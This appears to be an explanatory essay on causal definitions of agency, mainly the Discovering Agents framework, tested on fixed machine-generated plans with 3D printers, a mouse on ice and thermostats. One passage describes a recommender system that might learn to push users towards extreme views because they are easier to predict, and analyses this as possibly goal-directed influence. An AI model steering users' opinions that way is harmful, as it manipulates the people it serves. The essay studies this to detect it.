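# Causal and counterfactual definitions of agency applied to executing a fixed machine-generated plan

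## What is a fixed machine-generated plan, and why ask whether running it is agency?

A fixed machine-generated plan is a sequence of steps that a computer program works out in advance and a machine or person then carries out in order, without branching or revision. An everyday example is the instruction file that drives a 3D printer. Agency is, roughly, the capacity to act towards an end, though no definition is universally accepted. Under one family of definitions, a system is an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to have different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) turned that idea into a formal causal definition. Fixed plans are a hard case for this definition because the program would have written a different plan under different conditions, but the plan does not change once it is running, whatever happens.

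### Planner, plan and executor

The phrase "the AI's plan" conflates three things. The *planner* is the system that searches for a plan and outputs it. The *plan* is that output, such as a text, a file or a list of moves. The *executor* is whatever carries out the plan's steps as written. The three can be on different machines, and the planner and executor can run on different days.

Desktop 3D printing physically separates planning from execution. The printer melts a plastic thread, called filament, and deposits it in thin layers through a moving nozzle. A program called a slicer converts a digital model of the object into a file of instructions in a format called G-code. *One-Shot Camera-Based Extrusion Optimization for High Speed Fused Filament Fabrication* (Lin, Guidetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the G-code sets the nozzle's movements, the filament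 feed rate and various other settings, and the printer follows it. The slicer typically runs on a laptop, which the user can shut once the file is on a memory card. The planning happens only once, even if the user prints the same file ten times.

A slicer is a simple planner, since much of its work is conversion. More sophisticated planners compare alternatives. The essay *Feedback is central to agency* gives the example of an autonomous car whose software simulates many possible plans for the next few seconds or minutes.

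Lin and colleagues built something closer to this for printers. A nozzle brakes before a corner faster than the flow of plastic can slow down, so plastic piles up there. In their model, which treats the flow as constant during braking, the line is about 1.4 times as wide as intended when the nozzle has covered half its braking distance, and twice as wide at three quarters. Their method uses phone photographs of two test prints to estimate how sluggishly the particular printer responds, then solves for the feed commands that should keep the line at the right width. The result is ordinary G-code, which the printer executes as it would any other file. With it, the printer can run at 3600 mm a minute and leave a surface about as good as conventional printing gives at 1600. The optimiser would have produced a different file for a more sluggish printer.

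AI researchers were familiar with this division of labour by 1988, when Agre and Chapman criticised it in *What are plans for?*. They called it the plan-as-program view and summed it up as "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb", using "executive" to mean the executor.

When a print goes wrong, it helps to know which of the three we are talking about. *Spaghetti monster*, a help page from the printer manufacturer Prusa, covers prints that end as a tangle of loose plastic. The common causes it lists include an object coming off the print bed halfway through and an error in the sliced file. The result may look the same in both cases, but an error in the file is a fault in the plan, while an object can come loose even when the plan is good, for example because the bed was dirty.

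### Open-loop execution and closed-loop control

*Evaluating the printability of stl files with ML* (Henn, Hauptmannl and Gardi, 2025) describes what usually happens when a part tips over during printing. The printer does not detect the fall and keeps depositing plastic in the air until thin strings cover the bed. Each of these movements still follows the file. For example, the nozzle traces the outline of layer 140 at the correct height, even though layer 139 is not beneath it.

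Control engineers call this *open-loop execution*, which means carrying out steps without using any observation made after the plan became final. *Closed-loop control* chooses each step in the light of the observations so far. If $a_t$ is the step at time $t$ and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the observations up to that time, then

$$\text{open loop: } a_t = p_t \qquad\qquad \text{closed loop: } a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

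where $p_t$ is the $t$-th entry of the plan and $\pi$ is a *policy*, or decision rule: the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A fixed plan is itself a policy, of the special kind that ignores observations.

Several groups have added feedback to 3D printers. Petsiuk and Pearce (2020), in *Open Source Computer Vision-based Layer-wise 3D Printing Analysis*, cite estimates that about 20% of prints failed on early self-built machines and about 10% on more recent ones. In their system, a camera photographs the part after each layer. Software then takes less than a minute to compare the picture with what the G-code should have produced, and suspends the job if the deviation is critical. Brion and Pattinson (2022), in *Generalisable 3D printing error detection and correction via multi-head neural networks*, monitor printing on a finer scale, using webcam images of the nozzle tip.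 A neural network classifies the flow rate, speed, nozzle height and temperature as low, good or high, and the system corrects these settings while the print runs.

The contrast between open-loop and closed-loop control is less clean in real machines than in the two formulas. Most printers that don't sense the part still regulate the temperature of the nozzle and bed, as Henn and colleagues note, and that takes a sensor and a feedback loop. The same machine is therefore closed-loop about temperature and open-loop about whether there is anything under the nozzle. "Open-loop" has to be defined relative to a variable, which here is the state of the world that the plan is meant to affect. It also depends on the timescale. The system in *Vision-based FDM Printing for Fabricating Airtight Soft Actuators* (2023) splits the slicer's file into one file per layer and runs a cycle of printing, detecting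 and correcting for each, so it still runs a short fixed plan between checks.

### Interventions, counterfactuals and a small graph

The claim that a system "would have" done something else is a causal claim. Causal claims vary in strength, and Forney and Mueller sort them into associations, interventions and counterfactuals in *Causal Inference in AI Education*.

An association is a pattern in the records. Slicers can add a *brim*, a few extra lines of plastic around the base of a part that help it stick to the bed, and some do so automatically when the part has little contact with the bed. In a workshop's records, parts with brims might fail more often than parts without, because the difficult parts are the ones that get brims. An *intervention* sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. Printing the same difficult part with and without a brim shows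 that the brim helps.

A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in a particular past case, given what did happen, if one thing had been different. *Causality: a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, gives an example of how far this can differ from an intervention. Rain falls with probability 30%, a sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and only then, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. If someone intervenes by switching the sprinkler off whatever the weather, the grass will be green with probability 30%, thanks to the rain. But on a day when the sprinkler was on and the grass was green, the probability that the grass would have been green without the sprinkler is zero, because the sprinkler being on means there was no rain. The counterfactual calculation keeps the background of the actual day (no rain), switches off the sprinkler,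 and works out what would follow.

A *causal graph* shows which variable responds to which. Its nodes are variables and its arrows are direct influences. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, give the test for an arrow from A to B: intervene on A, hold everything else fixed, and see whether B responds. For the printer, five variables are enough:

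$$K \to P \to S \to O \leftarrow W$$

- $K$ is the description that the user gives the slicer of how well the bed will hold the part, firmly or weakly.
- $P$ is the plan, with a brim or without one.
- $S$ is the sequence of steps that the printer performs.
- $W$ is how well the bed really holds the part during the run.
- $O$ is the outcome, a finished part or a tangle.

Let the slicer add a brim exactly when $K$ is "weak", and let the part survive if it has a brim or if the bed holds firmly. (Real slicers and real beds are messier, and the bed's condition last week would normally have some influence on what the user types in today.)

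If the user changes $K$ from "firm" to "weak" and leaves the bed alone, the plan gains a brim and the printer lays one, so the graph has arrows from $K$ to $P$ and from $P$ to $S$. If somebody instead greases the bed after the slicer has finished, the steps stay the same but the outcome changes from a finished part to a tangle. The graph therefore has an arrow from $W$ to $O$ but none from $W$ to $S$, and that missing arrow is what "open-loop" means in the graph. A camera that halts the job when the part comes loose would add the arrow. The printer does respond to the file, since editing $P$ by hand changes $S$, but it doesn't respond to anything the file is about.

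For any of this to work, it must be clear what each variable stands for. Kenton and colleagues assume in *Discovering Agents* that the modeller has a definite procedure for measuring and setting every variable. Different choices of variables can give graphs with different arrows for the same machine.

### The puzzle

In one failed job, the user described the bed as firm, so the slicer left out the brim. The bed was in fact greasy, and the part came loose. Two counterfactual questions about the printer's movements have definite answers in the graph. If the user had described the bed as weak, the printer would have moved differently, because the slicer would have added a brim for it to lay, and the part would have survived the grease. If the bed had been clean but the description unchanged, the printer would have made the same movements and finished the part.

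A counterfactual definition of agency requires that a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Whether a 3D printer laying a brim meets this requirement depends on when the effects change, and whether the planner receives that information before the plan is final. The slicer, the software that plans the print, adds a brim because it holds the part down, and a well-designed slicer would leave it out if brims loosened parts. But if brims began to loosen parts after the file was already on the card, the printer would lay the brim anyway. The definition has to specify which of these two cases counts.

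The question arises for AI because some people propose building systems that output plans instead of acting, and hope that such systems would not be goal-directed. In an essay on agency for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list oracles, systems that only answer questions, among the non-agentic designs that a better understanding of agency might make possible. If someone carries out a system's plan exactly, it is not obvious whether any part of the process is goal-directed, or which part.

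The plan studied here has no branches and is never revised, and the executor follows it literally. Most plans that people or robots use are looser, and Agre and Chapman list several ways in which they can be. A planner that foresees a particular uncertainty can include a conditional branch. An executor can monitor conditions and return control to the planner when it gets into trouble. On the view Agre and Chapman prefer, a person treats a plan as one resource among others while continually redeciding what to do. They thought blind execution impossible in the real world, because outside events keep changing the robot's situation. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* likewise warns that an agent facing uncertainty cannot just plan a fixed sequence of steps. This is hard to fault as engineering advice, though the printer shows that blind execution works tolerably where the surroundings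 are predictable enough. The rigid case is useful for testing a definition because nothing learned during the run can affect the steps. A human executor who skips an absurd step falls outside this case, as does a machine with a complete table of what to do in every situation, because what it does next depends on the situation it finds.

There are three possible answers. The first is that agency is present only during planning, so the planner may be an agent, but the execution is a physical process, like the fall of dominoes that somebody set up earlier. The second is that agency is present throughout, because the planner, plan and executor form one system extended over time, and the steps are part of that system's activity even after the planner has shut down. The third is that the answer depends on how we describe the system, meaning which variables we include in the model and where we set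 the system's boundary. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar claim about agency in general, which they take to be relative to the "frame" that a model's variables define. Their example is a man whose sprinkler has broken. In a model whose only decision is whether to run the sprinkler, he has no agency, though he may still be free to walk around his garden.

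## How does the causal definition tell agents from other systems?

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their first example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. They contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops water as well as a valve chosen for the job, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

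This contrast draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. The firm picks a price because it expects that price to bring in profit, whereas the rock's size doesn't depend on its effect on the water. A test based only on what a system actually does could misclassify the rock as an agent, so Kenton and colleagues look at whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A system can pass this causal test without self-awareness or planning, both of which Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems (2020) lists among the ingredients.

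The condition that the firm "found out" matters a great deal, as a smaller example shows.

### The mouse on the ice

A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

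Kenton and colleagues describe one run with three variables: the mouse's choice $D$, its final position $X$ and its utility $U$. The choice affects the position and the position affects the utility, so the graph is $D \to X \to U$. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$\Pr(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

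$$\Pr(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is 0.4 here. The mouse should go right when this number is positive and left when it is negative. When it is zero, the choice makes no difference.

The graph $D \to X \to U$ would also describe a clockwork mouse that always rolls right, and that mouse would get the cheese just as often, 70% of the time. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues distinguish *object-level variables*, which stand for things that happen in one run, from *mechanism variables*, which stand for the rules by which those things depend on their causes. Each object-level variable has one mechanism variable, written with a tilde. For the mouse, $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is (the value of $p$), $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be (the value of $q$),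 and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, for example "always go right". The resulting *mechanised causal graph* has the original arrows, an arrow from each mechanism variable to its object-level variable, and possibly arrows between mechanism variables.

Suppose an experimenter changes $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it. Going left now gives a 70% chance of cheese, so the mouse changes its rule, which adds an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ to the graph. If the experimenter then restores $q$ to 0.9 and changes $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse will slip more often than not, so it should aim left to land on the right. It changes its rule again, which adds an arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$. The clockwork mouse rolls right in both cases, so its $\tilde D$ has no incoming arrows.

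Even a real mouse doesn't respond to every change. If $q$ falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still better, by 55% to 45%. Seeing no shift in the rule after one change is therefore only weak evidence against an arrow, although a single shift is enough to establish one.

The mouse's rule has to change, not just its move. Suppose the mouse can smell where the cheese is before it sets off, and its rule is "go towards the smell". If someone moves the cheese before a particular run, the mouse goes a different way under the same rule. Even a permanent change to $q$ wouldn't change the rule, because heading for the smell is best wherever the cheese usually is. But if $p$ fell to 0.25, heading away from the smell would work better, and a mouse that adapted would switch to that rule.

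Causal modelling normally assumes that mechanisms are independent of one another, so arrows between them are unusual. For example, countries differ in how high their land is, but the physical law that links altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them. An agent's decision rule is different because it depends on the other mechanisms. The arrows also seem to run backwards, because the way the mouse slides affects how it chooses, even though it chooses first. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as "ways for the future to influence the past", through the agent's model of the future. This involves no literal backward causation, because the mouse's rule reflects what usually happens after it chooses.

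### Changes before and after the policy

The experiments on $p$ and $q$ work only if the mouse can take account of them. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduced terms for interventions that agents can and cannot take account of. A *pre-policy intervention* is a change that someone makes and reveals before the agents choose their policies. A *post-policy intervention* comes after that choice, so the policies cannot take account of it. One calculates the effect of a pre-policy intervention by altering the game and then solving it, and the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then altering it.

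The running example has a worker who decides whether to go to university and a firm whose automated hiring system decides whether to offer a job. The system has data on whether the worker went to university, but not on whether the worker is hard-working. In one possible equilibrium, only hard-working people go to university, so the system offers jobs to those who went. If someone now forces the worker to go and the system has no record of the forcing, it keeps its old rule and may hire a lazy worker because of a degree that no longer indicates hard work. If instead the firm learns that a lottery assigns university places, it knows that a degree is no sign of hard work, and the system's best rule is then to offer everyone a job.

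Hammond and colleagues add that the difference between pre-policy and post-policy changes depends on what the agents know when they decide, not on the order of play. If someone moves the cheese at midnight and the mouse chooses its rule the next morning without knowing about the move, the change is post-policy for the mouse. When there are several agents, some may know about a change that others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to this case by having each agent decide based on the interventions it can see.

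In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable and a post-policy intervention sets an object-level one. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that faces the same ice many times and learns only from earlier runs. If the experimenter changes $q$ and keeps it changed, the mouse can notice and adapt. If the experimenter moves the cheese only in run 500, after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse cannot respond. The experimenter identifies the mouse's rule by watching many runs (strictly, infinitely many) after its learning has settled.

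An appendix to *Discovering Agents* partly answers the concern that modellers simply make up mechanism variables, by deriving them from an ordinary graph of repeated choices. In each round, a program picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule in round 2 depends on the reward in round 1, which depended on how the options pay out. If the modeller leaves the events of round 1 out of the graph, the path from payout to reward to rule becomes a direct arrow from payout to rule. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives the mechanised graph, in which an arrow between mechanisms represents learning across rounds.

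A system that acts only once gives no such derivation, so information about the change has to reach it in some other way. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is easy for people, because one can tell them.

### Terminal edges

Both the ice and the cheese affect the mouse's rule, but the mouse presumably wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting off effects and checking which responses remain. They do this with a *structural mechanism intervention*, which sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. The agent knows about the intervention because it changes a mechanism.

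Setting $q = 0.5$ breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, because the mouse then has an even chance of finding cheese wherever it ends up. If the experimenter then changes $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25, the advantage of going right is $(2p-1) \times 0 = 0$ both before and after, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule. Its response to the ice therefore depended entirely on the link between position and cheese.

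The mouse's response to the cheese passes the same test because $U$ has no further effects in the graph to cut off. But the mouse must also be responding because its choice helps it get the cheese. Setting $p = 0.5$ shows that it is, because the mouse then lands on a random side whatever it chooses and has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves.

An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ that meets both conditions is a *terminal edge*. In general:

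- $\tilde V$ must still respond to $\tilde W$ after some structural intervention has cut $W$ off from everything it directly affects.
- $\tilde V$ must not respond to $\tilde W$ once $V$ is cut off from everything it directly affects, however the experimenter does the cutting.

The requirement about $V$ excludes ordinary physical reactions. Suppose the rock in the pipe is soft and faster water wears it down. Its size would then respond to a change in the flow. But it would wear down in the same way if a pump set the water's speed regardless of the rock's size. The response doesn't depend on the rock's size having any effect, so there is no terminal edge and no decision.

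### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into two algorithms. Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by running the usual test on each ordered pair of variables, under every combination of settings of the others. It then runs the cutting tests on each arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal ones. If the arrows do not have the required form, for example because a variable has two mechanisms, the algorithm stops with an error.

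The mouse example has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Even if the other four variables had only two settings each, testing every pair would take 480 comparisons. These comparisons produce seven arrows: two between object-level variables, three from mechanisms to their own variables, and the two into $\tilde D$.

Algorithm 2 then identifies the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Everything else is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm classifies $D$ as a decision, $U$ as a utility and $X$ as chance. Its input doesn't specify that the mouse is the agent or that it wants cheese, whereas decision theory usually takes both as given. If three variables form a causal chain with no arrows between their mechanisms,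 the algorithm finds no agents.

The labels are useful in more complicated systems. In a common design for training AI systems by reward, an *actor* picks actions based on a *critic*'s predictions of how much reward each action will bring. The critic's rule responds to changes in how actions affect the world. The actor's rule doesn't when the critic's rule is held fixed, because the actor just follows the critic's predictions. The terminal edges fall into two unconnected pairs, so Algorithm 2 reports two agents, one trying to score well by the critic's predictions and the other trying to predict accurately. Paul Christiano had pointed out that a seemingly reasonable graph of this system, in which the actor is not an agent, implies that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward. The actor and critic together clearly are. Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser graph with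 a single agent, which is also accurate.

Kenton and colleagues' other main example is a recommender system that might learn to push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, and had concluded from a graph that this removed the incentive to change people's opinions. But if the user model is built from past click data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph then has a path from the way people's opinions shift to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence on users may be goal-directed, because the recommender adapts to how that influence works. There would be no such path if the influence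 were a side effect that played no part in shaping the policy.

### What the proof assumes

Theorem 1 of *Discovering Agents* states that, under five assumptions, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 recovers the true graph exactly, with the right arrows, decisions, utilities and agents. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to a single agent, and contains at least one decision and one utility.
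2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, given what the others do.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules for no reason.
4. Terminal edges only ever enter the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can set any mechanism to any deterministic rule.

Kenton and colleagues say that assumption 1 excludes interesting cases and call the other assumptions more benign. They show two ways it can fail. If a robot and a human share a single utility, Algorithm 2 treats them as one agent. If an agent's choice can affect its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves, the algorithm misses that agent and labels its choice and utility as chance variables.

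Assumption 2 looks more demanding for real systems, since it requires both perfect choice and perfect information. An easily satisfied mouse might keep going right as long as that gives it at least a 25% chance of cheese. When $q$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1, going right still gives a 30% chance, so the mouse keeps going right. An experimenter who stopped there would class it with the clockwork mouse. The experimenter would see the difference only after a harsher change, such as moving the cheese permanently to the left and raising $p$ to 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance on the right. Hammond and colleagues' more general framework lets the modeller specify that an agent settles for a good enough result, but Theorem 1 does not cover such agents.

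The information requirement is just as strict. If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse never learns of it, the mouse's rule stays the same and no arrow appears, though the mouse is as much an agent as before. A negative result may therefore mean that there is no agent, or that the agent did not know about the change. Hammond and colleagues likewise assume that every agent knows the parameters of the game. They say that one could relax this assumption, but they leave aside the complications this would add.

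Assumption 4 is also awkward, because it simply assumes that only a decision can pass the test. The theorem therefore shows that if a system really is a game between well-informed optimisers, the experiments will recover that game. It gives no independent reason to call everything with an incoming terminal edge an agent. The case for doing so has to rest on examples like the firm and the rock, which are fairly persuasive but not a proof.

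Much of the method survives without the full set of assumptions. Kenton and colleagues say that Algorithm 2 will still identify a decision under four weaker conditions:

- The model includes either the utility that the decision serves or some variable on the way to it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour.
- The experimenter can make changes that alter which policy is best.
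- The experimenter makes those changes in such a way that the agent's policy can respond to them.

Under these conditions the algorithm will not miss a decision, but it may also label as decisions some variables that are not, so a positive result needs checking. The abstract of the later journal version, republished as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), adds a qualification missing from the original: the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

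Interventions are easy in a simulation, but these experiments may never be run outside one. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, thinks this matters little. In a comment on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post presenting the work, he wrote that its main value was conceptual clarification, and that "whether there are practical causal inference algorithms or not is almost irrelevant". That seems right for the puzzle about plans, where the difficulty is to say which experiment would count, and hardly anyone doubts how a printer would behave in it.

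The modeller chooses which variables to include, and that choice affects the answer. Suppose someone models the mouse's choice and position but leaves out the cheese. The mouse still changes its rule when the ice changes, and position now has no further effects in the graph, so the algorithm labels position as the utility, as if the mouse wanted to be on the right. Leaving out a decision also changes the labels, because the algorithm then labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer and its blueprint. They also accept that whether a thermostat or a trained policy counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller includes the process that created it.

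## Does a plan being executed pass the causal test?

Suppose a planner chooses the direction instead of the mouse on the ice. The planner is a program that receives $p$, the chance that the mouse ends up on the side it heads for, and $q$, the chance that the cheese is on the right. It compares the two directions and prints a plan, either "go right" or "go left". Somebody then sets a switch on a toy mouse to match and lets it roll. The toy has no sensors, and the switch alone determines which way it heads. Whether anything here counts as an agent under the causal definition depends on when the experimenter intervenes and which variables the model includes.

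### Moving the cheese before and after planning

With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, the planner prints "go right", and the toy finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Now reverse the cheese, so that $q = 0.1$. If the planner receives the new value before it prints anything, it prints "go left" and the chance of cheese is again 0.70. If the reversal comes after somebody has set the switch, the toy rolls right anyway, and its chance is

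$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$$

In the mechanised graph, the early experiment produces an arrow from the rule for the outcome, $\tilde U$, to the rule for the plan, $\tilde P$, but the late experiment does not.

As with the real mouse, what counts as early depends on the information the planner has. If the planner is told at nine that someone will reverse the cheese at noon, and the toy sets off at one, the planner prints "go left" and the chance is 0.70.

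The planner can also allow for a possible reversal. If the cheese's position will be reversed with probability $r$ after planning, the cheese will be on the right with probability $0.9(1-r) + 0.1r = 0.9 - 0.8r$. This is below one half when $r$ is above 0.5, so a planner that receives $r = 0.6$ prints "go left", which gives a 54% chance of cheese. The plan accounts for the risk of a late change, but it can't depend on whether the change happens.

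The late experiment doesn't show that there was never an agent. Kenton and colleagues guarantee that a decision will be detected only if the experimenter makes changes in a way that the policy can respond to, and a reversal after printing doesn't meet that condition. It doesn't test the planner, just as moving the cheese after a real mouse has finished its run wouldn't test the mouse. The toy fails however early the change comes, because with its switch set to "right" it rolls right wherever the cheese is.

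### Leaving the plan in or out of the model

A longer plan needs more variables. Let $P$ be the plan, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the steps that the executor copies from it, and $U$ the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The plan affects the steps and the steps affect the outcome:

$$P \to A_1, \dots, A_n \to U$$

Algorithm 2 calls a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Applied to this system, it gives different labels for different models:

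| Variables in the model | When changes can happen | Decisions | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, steps, outcome | Before planning | The plan | The outcome |
| Steps, outcome | Before planning | The steps | The outcome |
| Plan, steps | Before planning | The plan | The steps |
| Plan, steps, outcome | Only after planning | None | None |

In the first row, if the experimenter changes which steps lead to success and tells the planner, the planner writes a different plan, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde P$. This edge meets the first condition for being terminal because $U$ has no further effects to cut off. To check the second condition, the experimenter cuts the plan off from the steps, for example by jamming the executor so that it runs a factory demonstration regardless of which file it holds. A planner that knows this has no reason to prefer one plan to another, so it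 stops responding to $\tilde U$. The edge is therefore terminal, which makes $P$ a decision and $U$ a utility.

The steps in this model are ordinary chance variables, because the mechanism $\tilde A_i$ is the executor's rule, "carry out entry $i$ of the file", and that rule stays the same when the route to success changes. There are arrows in the other direction, from the steps' mechanisms to the planner's. If someone rewired the toy mouse so that "left" on the switch made it roll right, an informed planner would print the opposite word. But the planner would stop responding to the wiring if the toy's direction no longer affected its chance of reaching the cheese, so these arrows aren't terminal. Like the ice, the executor comes between the choice and the result, and the planner has to allow for it.

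If the model omits $P$, each $\tilde A_i$ has to cover everything that determines step $i$, including the planning. If the experimenter changes the route to success early enough, the steps change, so there are arrows from $\tilde U$ into their mechanisms. These arrows are terminal, because a planner would have no reason to alter the steps if the outcome didn't depend on them. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the steps as decisions. It assigns them all to one agent because they are all linked to the same utility.

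In the last row, all changes happen after the plan is fixed, so none can alter it. The steps stay the same whatever happens to the route to success, so there are no arrows between mechanisms. Without terminal edges, Algorithm 2 finds no decisions, utilities or agent, as with a plain causal chain. This row has the same variables as the first and differs only in which experiments the modeller allows, so a list of variables is not enough to specify the model.

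A decision variable is something an agent sets, and the planner sets $P$, so labelling $P$ a decision doesn't make the file an agent. The planner has no object-level node of its own and appears in the graph only through its rule, $\tilde P$.

### The thermometer and its blueprint

Kenton and colleagues work through a similar example with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, or if the workshop read blueprints by another convention. The blueprint is therefore the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility, just as the plan is the decision and the outcome is the utility when the modeller includes a plan, its steps and its outcome.

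A second modeller leaves out the blueprint. The algorithm then labels the thermometer as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a slightly different thermometer. This seems to contradict the first model, in which the thermometer was an ordinary effect. Kenton and colleagues explain that the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each model. A new scale alters the mechanism only in the second model, where it is what kind of thermometer gets made. In the first, it is how the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer.

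The same explanation works for the steps of a plan. $\tilde A_1$ is the executor's copying rule if the model includes the plan, and whatever determines the first step if it doesn't. Both modellers are right about the quantity they measured, and the problem arises because they use one symbol for two quantities.

A third modeller includes the blueprint and the thermometer but not whether the readings are correct, so the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. Similarly, if a model of 3D printing leaves out the outcome, the planner appears to be aiming at a brim rather than a part that stays on the bed. That model is adequate for predicting which file the planner will produce today, but it is misleading about what an informed planner would do if brims stopped working.

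All three thermometer models contain a decision, so none matches a case where the analysis starts after planning. The thermostat is a closer parallel.

### Agency inherited from a creator

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat set to 20°C in a room at 18°C switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. Its rule hasn't changed, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

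The toy mouse fails for the same reason as the thermostat, because neither can change its rule when its actions start having different effects. This is true even though the thermostat constantly senses the temperature and the toy senses nothing.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They say the notion of agency relevant to detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes that process, though they admit that having to consider it "may seem inconvenient". A fixed plan is an extreme example. The printer lays a brim because brims hold parts down, but that reason affected the movements only through the slicer.

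In a comment on the post presenting Kenton and colleagues' paper, Tom Everitt said the thermostat inherits its agency from the humans who designed it. He took the same view of a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought an ant probably wouldn't quite. He called these thoughts half-developed, but the distinction is useful here because a plan being executed has only inherited agency.

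The planner may have inherited some of its agency too. The simple slicer described earlier adds a brim exactly when the user describes the bed as weak. If brims began to loosen parts, it would keep adding them, because it has no input for that fact. On its own, it fails the test in the same way as the thermostat, but it passes when considered together with the developers who wrote its rule. The toy mouse's planner does better because it calculates the best direction from $p$ and $q$. But a trapdoor in the right-hand square would not change its choice, since neither number can represent one. Whether a planner passes therefore depends on which changes its inputs can represent.

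MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring its speed by making changes on different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. This approach describes a 3D printing system better than a single label does. The steps don't adapt during a job, but the file can change between jobs if the planner receives new information, and the planner's own rules can change when its developers release a new version.

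### Is a verdict that depends on the frame still a verdict?

A sceptic might say that the test is uninformative, because whether it finds an agent in the same print job depends on how somebody draws the graph. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, raised a related worry in the comments under the post by Kenton and colleagues. To apply the definition to a physical system, one has to know what counts as its policy and what counts as a representation of its influence on the world. Carey doubted that these questions had objectively right or wrong answers, and thought the definition was better at showing how hard it is to identify agents than at showing how to identify them.

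Everitt replied that the paper derives mechanism variables from repeated choices. That works fairly well for a slicer, which writes many files, because one can vary the conditions and compare the files. It helps less with a plan that somebody commissions once for an unusual job.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" are meaningful only relative to the frame, meaning the variables in the model. This hardly refutes the sceptic. A better answer is that the modellers in the table above agree about every experiment. They would all predict that moving the cheese before planning changes the steps, and that moving it afterwards doesn't. Their labels differ because they are asking about different things. The labels can depend on the frame and still be factual, just as a train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track.

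Kenton and colleagues also advise that a frame include the means by which an agent might influence the world and the things that might matter to it, and that no value of one variable logically rule out a value of another. A model can therefore include both a plan file and the steps performed, because a faulty executor could depart from the file. It shouldn't include both the file and an exact transcript of it as separate variables, because the two could never differ.

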